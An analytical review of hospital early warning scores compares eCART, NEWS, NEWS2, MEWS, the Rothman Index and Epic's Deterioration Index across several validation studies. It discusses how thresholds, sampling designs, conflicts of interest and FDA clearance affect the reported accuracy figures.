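NEWS and eCART use different scales, so comparing a NEWS of 5 with an eCART of 94 requires a common reference. Edelson and colleagues chose NEWS, partly because it has two established triggers, 5 and 7.

1. They measured the recall of NEWS at 5, which was 51.5 per cent.
2. For each of the other scores they found the threshold with the closest recall. This was 94 for eCART, 6 for NEWS2, 3 for MEWS and 41 for both the Rothman Index and Epic's index.
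3. They compared precision at those thresholds. eCART came first and NEWS second, while NEWS2 (8.7 per cent), MEWS (8.2) and the Rothman Index (6.9) fell between NEWS and Epic's index.

For the upper trigger, they matched specificity instead. A NEWS threshold of 7 raises no alert on 98.5 per cent of observations without an event, and each of the other scores has a threshold within 0.3 points of that. False alerts are therefore almost equal, and the scores can be compared on the share of deteriorations they detect. eCART again came first and NEWS second, followed by NEWS2 (30.5 per cent), the Rothman Index (27.9), MEWS (27.6) and Epic's index.

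Byrd and colleagues, who had tested Epic's index in Minnesota, proposed fixed targets instead, with recall of at least 50 per cent at the lower threshold and precision of at least 10 per cent at the upper one. Every score at Yale except MEWS met both. The targets therefore did not distinguish eCART from Epic's index, although Epic's index raised about three times as many false alerts as eCART at the lower threshold.

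Matching scores on recall works badly when a score has few possible values. MEWS at 3 has a recall of only 43.7 per cent, and no other whole number of points comes closer to 51.5. A stricter threshold usually gives higher precision, so MEWS's precision of 8.2 per cent makes it look better against the Rothman Index and Epic's index than it would at equal recall, as the authors acknowledge.

The ranking of two scores can also change with the threshold. At the lower trigger, NEWS and the Rothman Index have the same recall, but the Rothman Index raises a false alert on 7.7 per cent of event-free observations and NEWS on 5.5 per cent. At the upper trigger, NEWS catches more deteriorations. Their AUROCs are 0.829 for NEWS and 0.828 for the Rothman Index. Because the two ROC curves enclose almost the same area, the Rothman curve must rise above the NEWS curve at looser thresholds, where both scores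 flag a larger share of patients. A hospital that wanted a loose screen to decide which patients a nurse should look at again might therefore prefer the Rothman Index, while one that sends a rapid response team to every alert would do better with NEWS.

eCART's advantage does not depend on the choice of point. The authors tabulated thresholds from a recall of 70 per cent up to a specificity of 99 per cent, and eCART had the highest precision at any given recall.

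### Counting stays instead of observations

The authors then counted each stay once, as flagged or not, based on the patient's highest score before the first deterioration, or before discharge if the patient did not deteriorate. They kept the thresholds they had matched on single observations.

| Score (lower / upper threshold) | Lower: stays flagged | Lower: deteriorations caught | Lower: median lead time | Upper: stays flagged | Upper: deteriorations caught | Upper: median lead time |
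|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART (94 / 97) | 20.3% | 83.8% | 22 h | 12.9% | 76.1% | 11 h |
| NEWS (5 / 7) | 31.8% | 84.2% | 31 h | 14.2% | 67.3% | 8 h |
| NEWS2 (6 / 8) | 29.5% | 82.2% | 28 h | 13.9% | 65.4% | 6 h |
| MEWS (3 / 4) | 36.3% | 82.6% | 26 h | 16.7% | 64.9% | 5 h |
| Rothman Index (41 / 24) | 21.0% | 70.7% | 20 h | 8.0% | 47.5% | 0 h |
| Epic's index (41 / 54) | 33.5% | 82.0% | 31 h | 10.5% | 53.7% | 1 h |

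At the lower threshold, eCART flagged 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS and caught 66 fewer deteriorations, out of roughly 14,000 caught by each. That is about 630 fewer patients flagged for each additional deterioration missed. Over the four and a half years, eCART flagged an average of 24 fewer patients a day across the seven hospitals. Of the patients eCART flagged, 19 per cent went on to deteriorate, compared with 12 per cent for NEWS.

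Recall is much higher when counted by stay than the 52 per cent at observation level because any alert earlier in the stay counts as a catch, however long before the event it came. On single observations, the Rothman Index has the same recall as NEWS but flags 8.2 per cent of them, compared with 6.0 per cent for NEWS. Counted by stay, it flags a third fewer patients than NEWS and misses 2,250 more deteriorations. Its alerts must be concentrated in fewer patients, perhaps because a sick patient's index stays low for days while NEWS briefly crosses 5 in many people.

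At the upper threshold, eCART flagged 4,809 fewer patients than NEWS and caught 1,473 more deteriorations. Epic's index flagged 13,495 fewer patients than NEWS, and a slightly larger share of the patients it flagged deteriorated (24 per cent, compared with 22). But it missed 2,271 deteriorations that NEWS would have caught, and in a comparison at equal recall across all thresholds, NEWS flagged fewer patients than Epic's index.

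The lead times run from the first alert to the first deterioration, with zero hours entered for every deterioration that a score missed. At the upper threshold the Rothman Index missed 52.5 per cent of them, so its median had to be zero however early its other alerts came. Epic's index missed 46.3 per cent, so its median fell just above the zeros, at one hour. The published quartiles imply that its median warning was somewhat under 39 hours among the patients it did catch, so the one-hour figure reflects missed deteriorations far more than late alerts.

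At the lower threshold, long lead times come partly from flagging many patients. NEWS and Epic's index had the longest, 31 hours, and each flagged about a third of all stays. In a quarter of deteriorations, the first NEWS alert came more than 110 hours before the event, and some of those alerts probably had little to do with it. Edelson and colleagues say the ideal lead time is unknown, but they cite earlier evidence that moving patients to intensive care within 4 to 6 hours after they meet the criteria for deterioration may improve outcomes.

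### How far the design can be trusted

A patient who spends three weeks on a ward has hundreds of scores, which in a pooled analysis would far outweigh those of a patient who stays two days. The researchers therefore drew one random observation from each stay and repeated the draw 100 times.

This gives every stay equal weight, which suits a comparison between scores. On a working ward, though, long-stay patients are there on every shift and can set off the same false alert repeatedly. Edelson and colleagues note that three earlier studies of Epic's index kept every observation and got lower AUROCs for all the scores they tested. Precision on a live ward may also be lower than the Yale figures.

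The scores also had to be compared at the same moments. Epic's index updates most often, so the study used its update times and carried forward the latest value of each other score. For example, an Epic score from 3 p.m. might be compared with a NEWS from 1 p.m. Any bias this introduces should favor Epic's index.

The researchers calculated NEWS, NEWS2, MEWS and eCART afterwards from stored records, while the software produced the Rothman and Epic scores at the time. Stored records are tidier than live ones because staff correct wrong values and enter some vital signs late. eCART and NEWS both had this advantage, and staff saw neither score, so the comparison between those two is the soundest in the study. NEWS's lead over Epic's index is less secure. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) reports that eCART lost less than 0.01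 in AUROC when calculated live. If Epic's index loses about as much, that would explain less than half of its 0.021 deficit.

Staff could see the Rothman and Epic scores, which may have changed what happened to patients. If a team responded to an alert and treated the patient successfully on the ward, no transfer followed and the alert counted as false. If a doctor moved the patient to intensive care because of the alert, it counted as correct. We can't tell from the data which effect was larger. Rapid response nurses received alerts on mobile devices in four of the seven hospitals, and the authors find the similar results in the other three reassuring. This is a weak check, since the hospitals differ in many other ways.

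NEWS2 had its own disadvantage, because a clinician is supposed to decide which patients go on its separate oxygen scale for people who retain carbon dioxide, and the study used a rule instead. The rule switched a patient to that scale for the rest of the stay after a blood test showed raised carbon dioxide while the patient was on oxygen. The result is fair evidence about an automated NEWS2 but weaker evidence about the score as British nurses use it.

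The study did not exclude patients receiving palliative care. Of the 16,693 deteriorations, 13,179 involved a transfer to intensive care. The other 3,500 or so, about a fifth, were deaths on the ward without a transfer, and some of these were probably expected. Patients who are expected to die often have very abnormal vital signs, which makes them easy to identify with any of the scores. Including them probably raises recall above what it would be for patients whom an alert could help.

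A more basic limitation is that nobody knows how many of the deteriorations surprised staff. According to Edelson and colleagues, the most important input in eCART is how much oxygen the patient needs. Whoever turns the oxygen up already knows the patient is getting worse. A correct alert can therefore count in full towards precision and recall without giving the team new information.

### Who ran the comparison

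Edelson and colleagues disclose that Edelson and Churpek hold a patent on eCART, for which the University of Chicago pays them royalties, and that Edelson has equity in AgileMD, the company that sells it. Both helped design the study. Edelson helped draft the paper, and Churpek worked on the statistics and obtained the funding from the US National Institutes of Health. Carey, who had full access to the data and takes responsibility for their accuracy, is also a co-author of the eCARTv5 validation.

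Other team members had no such interest to declare. The principal investigator, Deborah Rhodes, was Yale New Haven's chief quality officer, and two Yale researchers shared the statistical work. However, the hospital system was no longer neutral when the paper appeared in October 2024. Yale New Haven Health (2024) said that it had introduced eCART in all seven hospitals that January, based on these findings.

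A developer can influence a comparison without being dishonest, through the choice of outcome, thresholds and competing scores. Here the outcome is ward death or transfer to intensive care, which eCART's developers trained it to predict. This puts the Rothman Index at a disadvantage, because it does relatively better at predicting death alone. Epic's index is at less of a disadvantage, because it is also meant to predict death and unplanned transfer. The thresholds look fair, because the authors based them on NEWS and published results for many others.

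The result for Epic's index can also be checked against Epic's own figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the AUROCs that Epic had reported from three sites and got 0.80. The Yale study found 0.808, so there is no sign that it made eCART's rival look worse than Epic's tests did. These data include no comparable outside check for eCART.

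Studies of the Rothman Index have had the same problem. *Measuring the modified early warning score and the Rothman Index* (Finlay, Rothman and Smith, 2014) compared it with MEWS when Finlay worked for PeraHealth, the company that then sold it. Staff of its later vendor, Spacelabs, co-wrote *The Rothman Index predicts unplanned readmissions to intensive care* (Stahel, Belk and colleagues, 2024), which reported on another use for it. In 2018 Fitzpatrick and colleagues cited evidence that the index outperformed MEWS. It did so at Yale too, with an AUROC of 0.828 compared with 0.757. But NEWS, which is free, did just as well there, and a comparison with MEWS alone could not have shown that.

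### Replies and later evidence

An Epic spokesperson responded to the study in a statement to Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic deterioration index falls short*), saying that the index had done well in other academic studies and in clinical use, including at Vanderbilt, where it had predicted deterioration better than MEWS and NEWS. The spokesperson added that hospitals could use whichever model worked best for them. The Yale paper had already offered an explanation for the Vanderbilt result. Vanderbilt's researchers counted calls to the rapid response team as deterioration, and staff who could see Epic's score may have made some of those calls because of it.

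In an invited commentary in the same journal, Amol Verma of the University of Toronto wrote that "the evidence base for early warning scores remains surprisingly thin", according to Inside Precision Medicine. Verma argued that many scores have serious methodological flaws or have never been tested externally, and that only a few studies have shown that using one improves patients' outcomes. This last point applies to eCART as much as to its rivals, because the Yale study measured predictions on past patients and could not show whether acting on them helps.

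No independent team appears to have repeated the six-score comparison. The review by Patel and colleagues comes closest for Epic's index, with a pooled AUROC of 0.79 across seven studies and 15 sites, but seven of those sites are the Yale hospitals, which account for two-thirds of the patients. The review did not test eCART or the Rothman Index. Churpek and colleagues again found eCART ahead of NEWS, by almost the same margin as at Yale. Their study involved the same developers, and some of its test hospitals are in Connecticut and Rhode Island, so the two studies probably share some patients.

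## eCART in 28 hospitals: how sampling and live data change the result

At Yale New Haven, eCART had an AUROC of 0.895 and NEWS had 0.829. In a much larger test of the same version, eCARTv5, Churpek and colleagues got 0.834 for eCART and 0.766 for NEWS. Part of the drop comes from differences between the hospitals and part from which observations each study counted. The choice of observations matters to any hospital estimating how many false alerts to expect.

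The developers trained the model on 901,491 admissions to seven hospitals in Illinois between 2006 and 2022. They then tested it in 21 hospitals in Florida, Wisconsin, Connecticut and Rhode Island, first on 1,769,461 past admissions and then on 205,946 later ones, which the software scored live.

### How the developers built the model

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Rapid Diagnostic of Risk in Hospitalized Patients Using Machine Learning*, the registration of a trial of eCARTv5, gives the model's history. The first version was a plain logistic regression with 16 inputs, based on nearly 60,000 patients at one hospital. The second, eCARTv2, had 27 inputs and let each one's effect follow a smooth curve. The current version uses gradient-boosted trees and 97 inputs, including age, body mass index, vital signs and their trends, blood results and the time of day. It also uses what nurses and respiratory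 therapists record, such as how much oxygen the patient is getting and the Braden scale, which rates the risk of pressure sores.

For training, the developers divided each stay into eight-hour blocks and predicted whether the patient would go to intensive care or die on the ward before the block ended. Nurses check sick patients more often, and the blocks keep those patients from adding extra rows to the training data. The tests instead counted any deterioration within 24 hours of a score.

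The developers filled in missing values with the last known value. For blood gases and lactate, they did this for only 24 hours, because doctors tend to order those tests when a patient is getting worse, and an old result is a poor guide to the patient's current state. Where there was no earlier value to use, they left the value missing, which tree-based models can handle.

The developers also discarded non-events until half of the training rows were events. Because this inflates the predicted risks, they transformed the output before converting it to a score from 0 to 100. Innolitics' *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite (“eCART”)* (2024), which reproduces the model's clearance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that the score is based on specificity. About 3 per cent of observations not followed by deterioration score 97 or more, and about 7 per cent score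 93 or more. The default alert thresholds are 93 and 97. Staff see the score with the odds of deterioration that the developers observed at that level.

### Results in 21 other hospitals

In the test on past admissions, the researchers recalculated every score each time a new observation entered the record. This gave 132.9 million observations, with a median of 46 per stay. Deterioration followed within 24 hours in 1.3 per cent of them. The table gives the AUROCs as printed in the paper.

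| Health system | Stays | eCARTv5 | eCARTv2 | NEWS | MEWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 246,949 | 0.861 | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.730 |
| Second | 592,504 | 0.872 | 0.754 | 0.808 | 0.749 |
| Third | 930,008 | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.744 | 0.674 |
| All | 1,769,461 | 0.834 | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.704 |

eCARTv5 was ahead of NEWS by 0.063 to 0.086. Both did worst in the third system, where records more often lacked breathing-rate trends, which suggests that staff recorded the rate less often. Both scores rely on breathing rate, so sparse readings probably hurt both.

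In the third system, the table gives eCARTv2 a higher AUROC than eCARTv5, although according to the text eCARTv5 came first in every hospital. The table probably has eCARTv2's figures for the second and third systems swapped. For the other three scores, the average across systems, weighted by number of observations, is within 0.001 of the pooled AUROC. For eCARTv2, that average is 0.792 as printed, compared with a pooled 0.775, but 0.776 if the two figures are switched back. The live results also fit a swap, with eCARTv2 at 0.819 in the second system and 0.774 in the third. If the figures were swapped, eCARTv5 beat eCARTv2 by about 0.05 in the third system.

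The next table gives the results at the usual thresholds. The last column follows from recall, precision and the event rate.

| Score and threshold | Recall | Precision | Alerts per 100,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 93 | 51.8% | 9.0% | 7,500 |
| NEWS 5 | 49.7% | 5.4% | 12,100 |
| MEWS 3 | 38.9% | 5.7% | 9,000 |
| eCARTv2 21 | 37.4% | 8.2% | 6,000 |
| eCARTv5 97 | 38.6% | 14.2% | 3,600 |
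| NEWS 7 | 28.0% | 9.9% | 3,700 |
| MEWS 4 | 22.6% | 10.4% | 2,900 |
| eCARTv2 35 | 24.7% | 12.2% | 2,700 |

At the lower threshold, eCARTv5 raised over a third fewer alerts than NEWS and caught slightly more of the observations that preceded a deterioration. At the upper threshold, it caught 38 per cent more of them with almost the same number of alerts. Its median warning time was 16 hours at the lower threshold, compared with 17 for NEWS, and 5 hours at the upper threshold, compared with 3 for NEWS.

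The choice of outcome also affects the results. In the figures Innolitics gives for death alone, eCARTv5's AUROC rises to 0.923 and its recall at a score of 93 rises to 75.8 per cent. Precision falls to 1.9 per cent, because death followed only 0.2 per cent of observations.

Churpek and colleagues checked calibration on the live admissions. Predicted and observed rates agreed closely at low scores, but the model underestimated the risk at high ones. They report a calibration intercept of 0.36 and a slope of 1.07. If both come from a single fitted line, a predicted risk of 1 per cent corresponds to an observed rate of about 1 per cent, and a predicted 20 per cent to about 25 per cent. A hospital that set its alarm at a given predicted risk would therefore call the team later than it intended.

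### Subgroups

The researchers compared the scores in 19 groups of patients, and eCARTv5 had the highest AUROC in all of them. Its AUROC was lowest in patients with heart failure (0.810) and highest in obstetric patients (0.909), and it was higher in patients under 34 (0.861) than in those aged 65 to 78 (0.822). The AUROC for NEWS ranged from 0.745 to 0.793.

An AUROC does not show how well a fixed threshold works in each group. Black and White patients had almost the same AUROC (0.831 and 0.833), but the counts in Innolitics show that at a threshold of 93, eCARTv5 caught 48.1 per cent of the observations before a deterioration in Black patients and 52.3 per cent in White patients. At 97, it caught 34.9 and 39.1 per cent. Precision was also slightly lower for Black patients, so the missed cases were not offset by a smaller share of false alerts. The FDA summary reports that every racial group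 met the performance targets for AUROC and recall, but it does not give the targets.

eCARTv5 had a good AUROC (0.858) in COVID-19 patients. At a threshold of 93, it caught 70 per cent of their pre-deterioration observations, but it flagged about one in six of all their observations, more than twice the rate for all patients.

### Why eCART scores 0.834 here and 0.895 at Yale

Edelson and colleagues drew one random observation from each stay at Yale, while Churpek and colleagues used all of them. An invented ward shows how much this can matter. Nine patients stay two days, have 20 observations each, always score 1 on NEWS and go home. A tenth has chronic lung disease and stays for weeks without deteriorating. This patient has 220 observations, half of which score 6 and half 1. An eleventh patient, who is about to go to intensive care, scores 5. That score is higher than 72.5% of the other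 patients' observations if all of them are used, but higher than 95% on average if one is drawn at random from each stay.

With one random observation per stay, the deteriorating patient outscores nine of the ten healthy patients every time and the tenth half the time, so the AUROC is 0.95. The same score applied to every observation from the same patients ranks the deteriorating patient higher in 290 of 400 comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.73.

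The difference goes in the same direction in real data. Yale New Haven is almost certainly one of the three health systems in the larger study, since Yale's ethics board approved the research. On past admissions, no system's AUROC exceeded 0.872 for eCARTv5 or 0.808 for NEWS. If Yale is one of the three, both scores had AUROCs at least 0.02 lower there than in the Yale comparison. The age of the data explains some of this gap, because the past admissions go back to 2009 and eCARTv5 did better on those from 2020 to 2023 (0.849) than on earlier ones (0.824). But in the live test of 2023 and 2024, eCARTv5 still did not exceed 0.873 in any system.

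The rest of the difference between 0.834 and 0.895 comes from the other hospitals, especially the third system, which supplied 57 per cent of the observations.

Churpek and colleagues tried to rule out bias from repeated observations by resampling stays 100 times, and they report similar results. This method usually includes every observation from each stay it draws, so long stays still count for more. It gives more accurate confidence intervals but doesn't reproduce the Yale design.

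CHAI's *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite*, a registry entry for AgileMD's product, lists 0.834 from the first study and 0.895 from a second one but does not mention that the studies sampled differently. Readers who don't know this may think the model has improved.

### One score for every hour

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania counted in a third way, with one score for every hour a patient spent on a ward, whether or not anyone had taken a new measurement. They used a recurrent neural network, which processes measurements in the order they were taken, to calculate each score from the previous six hours of 61 inputs. They trained it on data from four hospitals and tested it on patients discharged between April and June 2019, after the training period. They called this a simulated prospective test because each prediction used only earlier data.

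The network had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.60 for NEWS. At a recall of 50 per cent, staff would have had to answer 29 alerts from the network to find one real deterioration, or 50 alerts from NEWS. The network flagged 58 per cent of stays at least once. The Pennsylvania team doubted that any of the models they tested was ready for live use.

| Study | Observations counted | NEWS: AUROC | Model: AUROC | NEWS: alerts per true one | Model: alerts per true one |
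|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelson and colleagues | one at random per stay | 0.829 | 0.895 | 10.5 | 5.8 |
| Churpek and colleagues | every new entry in the record | 0.766 | 0.834 | 18.5 | 11 |
| University of Pennsylvania | every hour | 0.600 | 0.723 | 50 | 29 |

The alert figures are for a recall of about 50 per cent. The absolute numbers differ almost fivefold between rows, but in every row the model needs a little over half as many alerts as NEWS to find one deterioration. The AUROC gap between eCARTv5 and NEWS is also nearly the same in the first two rows. A hospital choosing between a model and NEWS can therefore rely on any of these designs to some extent. The first row underestimates how many alerts nurses will answer, while the other two overestimate it because most hospitals would silence repeated alerts.

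Hourly scoring is a harder test for at least two reasons. Between measurements the score relies on old values, and all 24 hours before a transfer count equally, including those when the patient's readings were still normal. If a study scores each new entry instead, the last hours before a transfer count many times over, because nurses are then measuring often. Churpek and colleagues used the eight-hour blocks to remove this effect from their training data, but not from their tests. The effect can also lower a score's results, because nurses often measure sick patients who never deteriorate. The counting method cannot account for the whole difference, because the Pennsylvania hospitals also had different patients and the team left out stays shorter than 24 hours.

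The Pennsylvania test also included a logistic regression on the same inputs as the network. It did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.71 and 32 alerts for each true one. This bears on why eCARTv5 beats eCARTv2, for which Churpek and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: its tree-based method, its use of trends and its more recent training data. They did not test these separately. Their group had earlier found that tree-based methods predicted better than the regression behind eCARTv2, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, so the trees probably account for some of the gain. But the Pennsylvania result suggests that a more complex method need not add much when the inputs stay the same.

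### Live scores and stored records

Stored records are more complete and accurate than the data live software receives, because staff enter some measurements late and correct mistakes afterwards. If a nurse measures a patient's breathing rate at 2 p.m. but enters it at 3.10 p.m. with the time of measurement, a 2 p.m. score calculated from the stored record includes the new rate, while the live score at 2 p.m. used the morning's value. A mistyped pulse of 180 can raise the live score but be corrected before researchers analyse the data.

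Churpek and colleagues tested the effect of live data by running eCARTv5 on live feeds and keeping the first score it produced for each moment. Their March 2024 preprint covered 46,330 live admissions to 10 hospitals, and the published paper extended this to 205,946 admissions in all 21 hospitals. eCARTv5 had an AUROC of 0.828 on live data, compared with 0.834 on past admissions.

That comparison mixes the move to live data with a change in each system's share of the observations. The AUROC rose from 0.807 to 0.817 in the third system, hardly changed in the second and fell slightly in the first. The pooled AUROC fell because the third system, where every score performed worst, supplied 80 per cent of the live observations but only 57 per cent of the earlier ones.

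A more direct comparison used 162,335 of the live admissions, all from the third system. The researchers recalculated eCARTv5 scores for these admissions from stored records and got an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.817 live. The live software had produced 12 per cent more scores, with an average of 53 instead of 49. The researchers suggest corrected values and backdated vital signs as causes, but did not measure how much each contributed.

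The loss of 0.008 is small next to eCARTv5's lead of about 0.06 over NEWS. The researchers did not calculate NEWS live, so its figures still benefit from tidy records. An automated NEWS would have the same delays, but a nurse who adds up the points at the bedside would avoid them, because the nurse has the new readings before the computer does.

The Pennsylvania test was prospective only in its timing, because the team worked from stored records. It shows how a model performs with hourly scoring, while the eCARTv5 test shows how one performs on live data. Neither study tested hourly scoring on live data.

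### Clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration

On 21 June 2024, the FDA cleared eCARTv5 as a class II device, the middle of the agency's three risk classes. AgileMD used the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The comparison product was CLEWICU, which predicts breathing failure and unstable circulation in intensive care patients. The company also cited the Rothman Index software as a reference because it gives ward patients a numerical score.

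The rules for this type of device require validation on independent data, and the manufacturer must state recall, specificity and precision as both counts and percentages, so anyone can check the alert rates from the public documents. The rules do not require evidence that alerts prevent deaths. For eCART, that evidence comes from non-randomized studies such as *Multicenter Impact of a Real Time Early Warning System on Mortality*, by Edelson, Rhodes and colleagues.

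The clearance covers adults on wards. The software may use only data that a nurse or other professional has confirmed, so a bedside monitor cannot raise the score by itself, and doctors must not base treatment on the score alone.

Edelson and colleagues note that in 2022 the FDA clarified that software that uses health records to detect deterioration and alert staff is a medical device. By October 2024 the agency had cleared only two general early warning scores, eCARTv5 and the Rothman Index. It had not cleared Epic's index, the most widely available. Edelson and colleagues call for more oversight, which would probably help AgileMD because its product, eCART, is already cleared. Edelson holds equity in the company.

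They also cite critics who object that the FDA clears such software without peer-reviewed evidence and by comparing it with products that use no AI. The second objection hardly applies to eCARTv5, since CLEWICU also uses machine learning. The first applies in part, because Churpek and colleagues posted their preprint three months before the clearance, but the peer-reviewed paper appeared nine months after it.

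## Epic's Deterioration Index: one widely used score, conflicting results

Epic's Deterioration Index performed worse than NEWS in every Yale New Haven hospital, yet it is available to more American hospitals than any other deterioration model. Epic supplies the record system for 43.7 per cent of the country's acute care market and 56.9 per cent of its hospital beds, according to figures quoted in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026). The company released the index in 2017, and hundreds of hospitals have adopted it, according to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023).

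### What Epic has made public

The index gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. It uses 31 items from the record, including vital signs, blood results, nursing assessments and age (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*).

The method is ordinal logistic regression, which extends logistic regression to outcomes that have an order of severity. Epic trained the index to predict two events. The less severe is an escalation of care within 12 hours, meaning a transfer to intensive care or a call to the rapid response or resuscitation team. The more severe is death within 38 hours. In the usual form of the method, both events share one weighted sum of the inputs, *s*, and only the constant differs:

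risk of escalation or death = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*b*₁ + *s*)))

risk of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*b*₂ + *s*)))

Since death is rarer, *b*₂ is lower than *b*₁. In the model, a fast breathing rate multiplies the odds of both events by the same factor, although in reality it may matter more for one than the other. Epic lets hospitals set a medium and a high threshold to match the two events.

Epic has kept many other details of the index secret. Cummings, Ansari and colleagues noted in *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (2021) that Epic had not shared details of the model's structure, parameters or training. Byrd and colleagues could describe the type of model two years later, but not the patients in its training data, and Epic published no results by race, ethnicity, age or sex. When Edelson and colleagues published the Yale comparison in October 2024, there was still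 no peer-reviewed study of how Epic had developed the index.

Epic's own accuracy figures for the index depend heavily on how its predictions are counted. The company first evaluated the index once per stay and reported a mean AUROC of 0.801. In late 2022 it switched to evaluating every score, which it said was closer to what clinicians experience, and reported a mean of 0.710. The 0.80 that Patel and colleagues pooled from Epic's documents is probably the older, stay-level figure. The index's AUROC of 0.808 at Yale was calculated from single observations, so the comparable Epic figure is the much lower 0.710.

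### Minnesota: a test that staff could not see

The University of Minnesota's health system turned the index on in 2020 without showing the scores to anyone on the wards. Byrd and colleagues then analysed 4.2 million scores from 13,918 stays at eight hospitals, two of them academic and three rural, during the first five months of 2021. In 1,436 stays (10.3 per cent), the patient went on a ventilator, moved to intensive care or died. The researchers left out events that followed an order for comfort care, so most expected deaths did not count.

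When every score was judged by what happened in the next 12 hours, the AUROC was 0.759. When the highest score of each stay was judged by whether an event happened at any later time, it was 0.685. The AUPRC was higher for stays (0.248) than for single scores (0.039) because an event followed only 0.7 per cent of scores but occurred in 10.3 per cent of stays. Compared with a score that ranks patients at random, the AUPRC was about 5.6 times as high for single scores and 2.4 times as high for stays, so after this adjustment both measures were better for single scores.

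The outcome and the time window also changed the result:

| Outcome | AUROC, within 3 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | 0.848 | 0.783 | 0.728 | 0.677 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.784 | 0.759 | 0.719 | 0.681 |
| Death | 0.863 | 0.872 | 0.877 | 0.868 |
| Any of these | 0.782 | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.707 |

The index predicts death about as well three days ahead as three hours ahead, probably because age and long-standing illness strongly predict death. Its accuracy for transfers and ventilation drops quickly when it predicts further ahead. Its accuracy for the combined outcome follows much the same pattern as for transfers alone, so transfers must make up most of the events.

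In Minnesota, the index caught half of the observations that preceded an event at a threshold of 37.4, and staff would have had to check 48 flagged scores to find one that was followed by an event. At Yale, it also caught half at a threshold of 41, but staff would have had to check only 16. Part of the difference comes from the event rate, which was 0.7 per cent in Minnesota and 1.1 per cent at Yale. At Yale's event rate, Minnesota's figure would fall from 48 to about 29. The rest comes from false alerts, which the index raised on 15.5 per cent of event-free observations in Minnesota and 8.5 per cent at Yale.

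Byrd and colleagues also tested a threshold of 68.3, chosen to give a precision of 10 per cent, the highest the index could reasonably reach. Recall at that threshold was only 7.9 per cent. A threshold of 63.9 gave the best F1, with a recall of 10.8 per cent and a precision of 8.2 per cent. The index overestimated risk throughout, so a hospital can't read the score as a patient's percentage risk of deterioration.

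The same threshold performed differently across patient groups. At 63.9, recall in patients under 60 was 0.56 times that in older patients, but precision was 1.56 times as high. In effect, patients under 60 had to be sicker to reach the threshold. Recall was also lower in American Indian and Alaska Native patients, at 0.64 times that in White patients, but only 33 of their stays included a deterioration. Byrd and colleagues add that if a hospital sent White patients to intensive care sooner, such a gap would appear even if the model were fair.

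The researchers also read the records of 50 patients who had deteriorated. They found no clearly preventable cases, because staff mostly knew already that the patient was critically ill or had moved the patient to intensive care in time. The sample is small, but it supports the suspicion that many correct alerts give staff no new information.

### Michigan and San Diego

The index performed better in Michigan. Cummings and colleagues tested it in 2023 at the University of Michigan and at Hurley Medical Center, a separate health system, and the stay-level AUROC was 0.83 at both. Patel and colleagues list 44,202 stays at the University of Michigan, with deterioration in 4.5 per cent, and 11,083 at Hurley, with deterioration in 2.5 per cent.

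The two studies nearly agree when every score counts, with an AUROC of 0.768 to 0.780 in Michigan and 0.759 in Minnesota. They differ more when each stay counts once. The stay-level AUROC was higher than the observation-level one in Michigan but lower in Minnesota, so there is no fixed way to convert one to the other. One possible reason for the difference is that the Minnesota definition of deterioration included more than twice as many patients, many of whom may have moved to intensive care for closer monitoring rather than because of a sudden decline. Leaving out deaths after comfort care orders probably also removed some cases that the index would have predicted easily, since it predicts death best.

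In San Diego, Shashikumar, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Model*, compared the index with DETERIO, a neural network they had trained at the same two hospitals. They argued that deaths and transfers depend too much on local habits, so they counted a patient as deteriorating only if the patient needed drugs to support the heart or blood pressure, became severely short of oxygen or went on a ventilator. They tested both models on 13,750 later stays, scoring patients hourly and silencing alarms for six hours after each one. DETERIO had an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.721 for the index.

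The team also compared alarms per stay. At a similar specificity of 92 to 93 per cent, DETERIO caught 45.5 per cent of deteriorating patients and the index caught 30.0 per cent. The index raised about 0.004 false alarms per patient-hour, or roughly three a day on a ward of 30 patients, so neither system would have overwhelmed the nurses.

DETERIO had the advantage of being trained on data from these hospitals and on this outcome, while Epic had trained the index elsewhere on transfers, team calls and deaths. Three of the paper's authors had also founded a company that sells such tools. Shashikumar and colleagues calculated the index's 0.721 from hourly scores, so the closer comparison is Minnesota's 0.759, and the index did worse in San Diego. Their discussion instead treats 0.721 as a stay-level result and compares it with Minnesota's 0.685, which makes it look like an improvement.

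| Study | Outcome | Window | Scores counted | Compared with | AUROC of the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Ventilation, intensive care or death | 12 hours | Every score | Nothing | 0.759 |
| Minnesota | The same | Rest of stay | Highest per stay | Nothing | 0.685 |
| Michigan and Hurley | Death, intensive care and similar emergencies | Rest of stay | Highest per stay | PICTURE, a Michigan model | 0.83 at both |
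| San Diego | Heart or blood pressure drugs, severe lack of oxygen or ventilation | 12 hours | One an hour | DETERIO (0.775) | 0.721 |

Patel and colleagues' pooled AUROC of 0.79 obscures these differences. It combines stay-level figures from Michigan, hourly ones from San Diego and random single observations from Yale, and it leaves out Minnesota. They attribute 97 per cent of the variation between their 15 sites to real differences rather than chance. Even among patients with COVID-19, the AUROC ranged from 0.63 in one study of 500 patients to 0.80 in Michigan.

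### Why the ranking against NEWS changes

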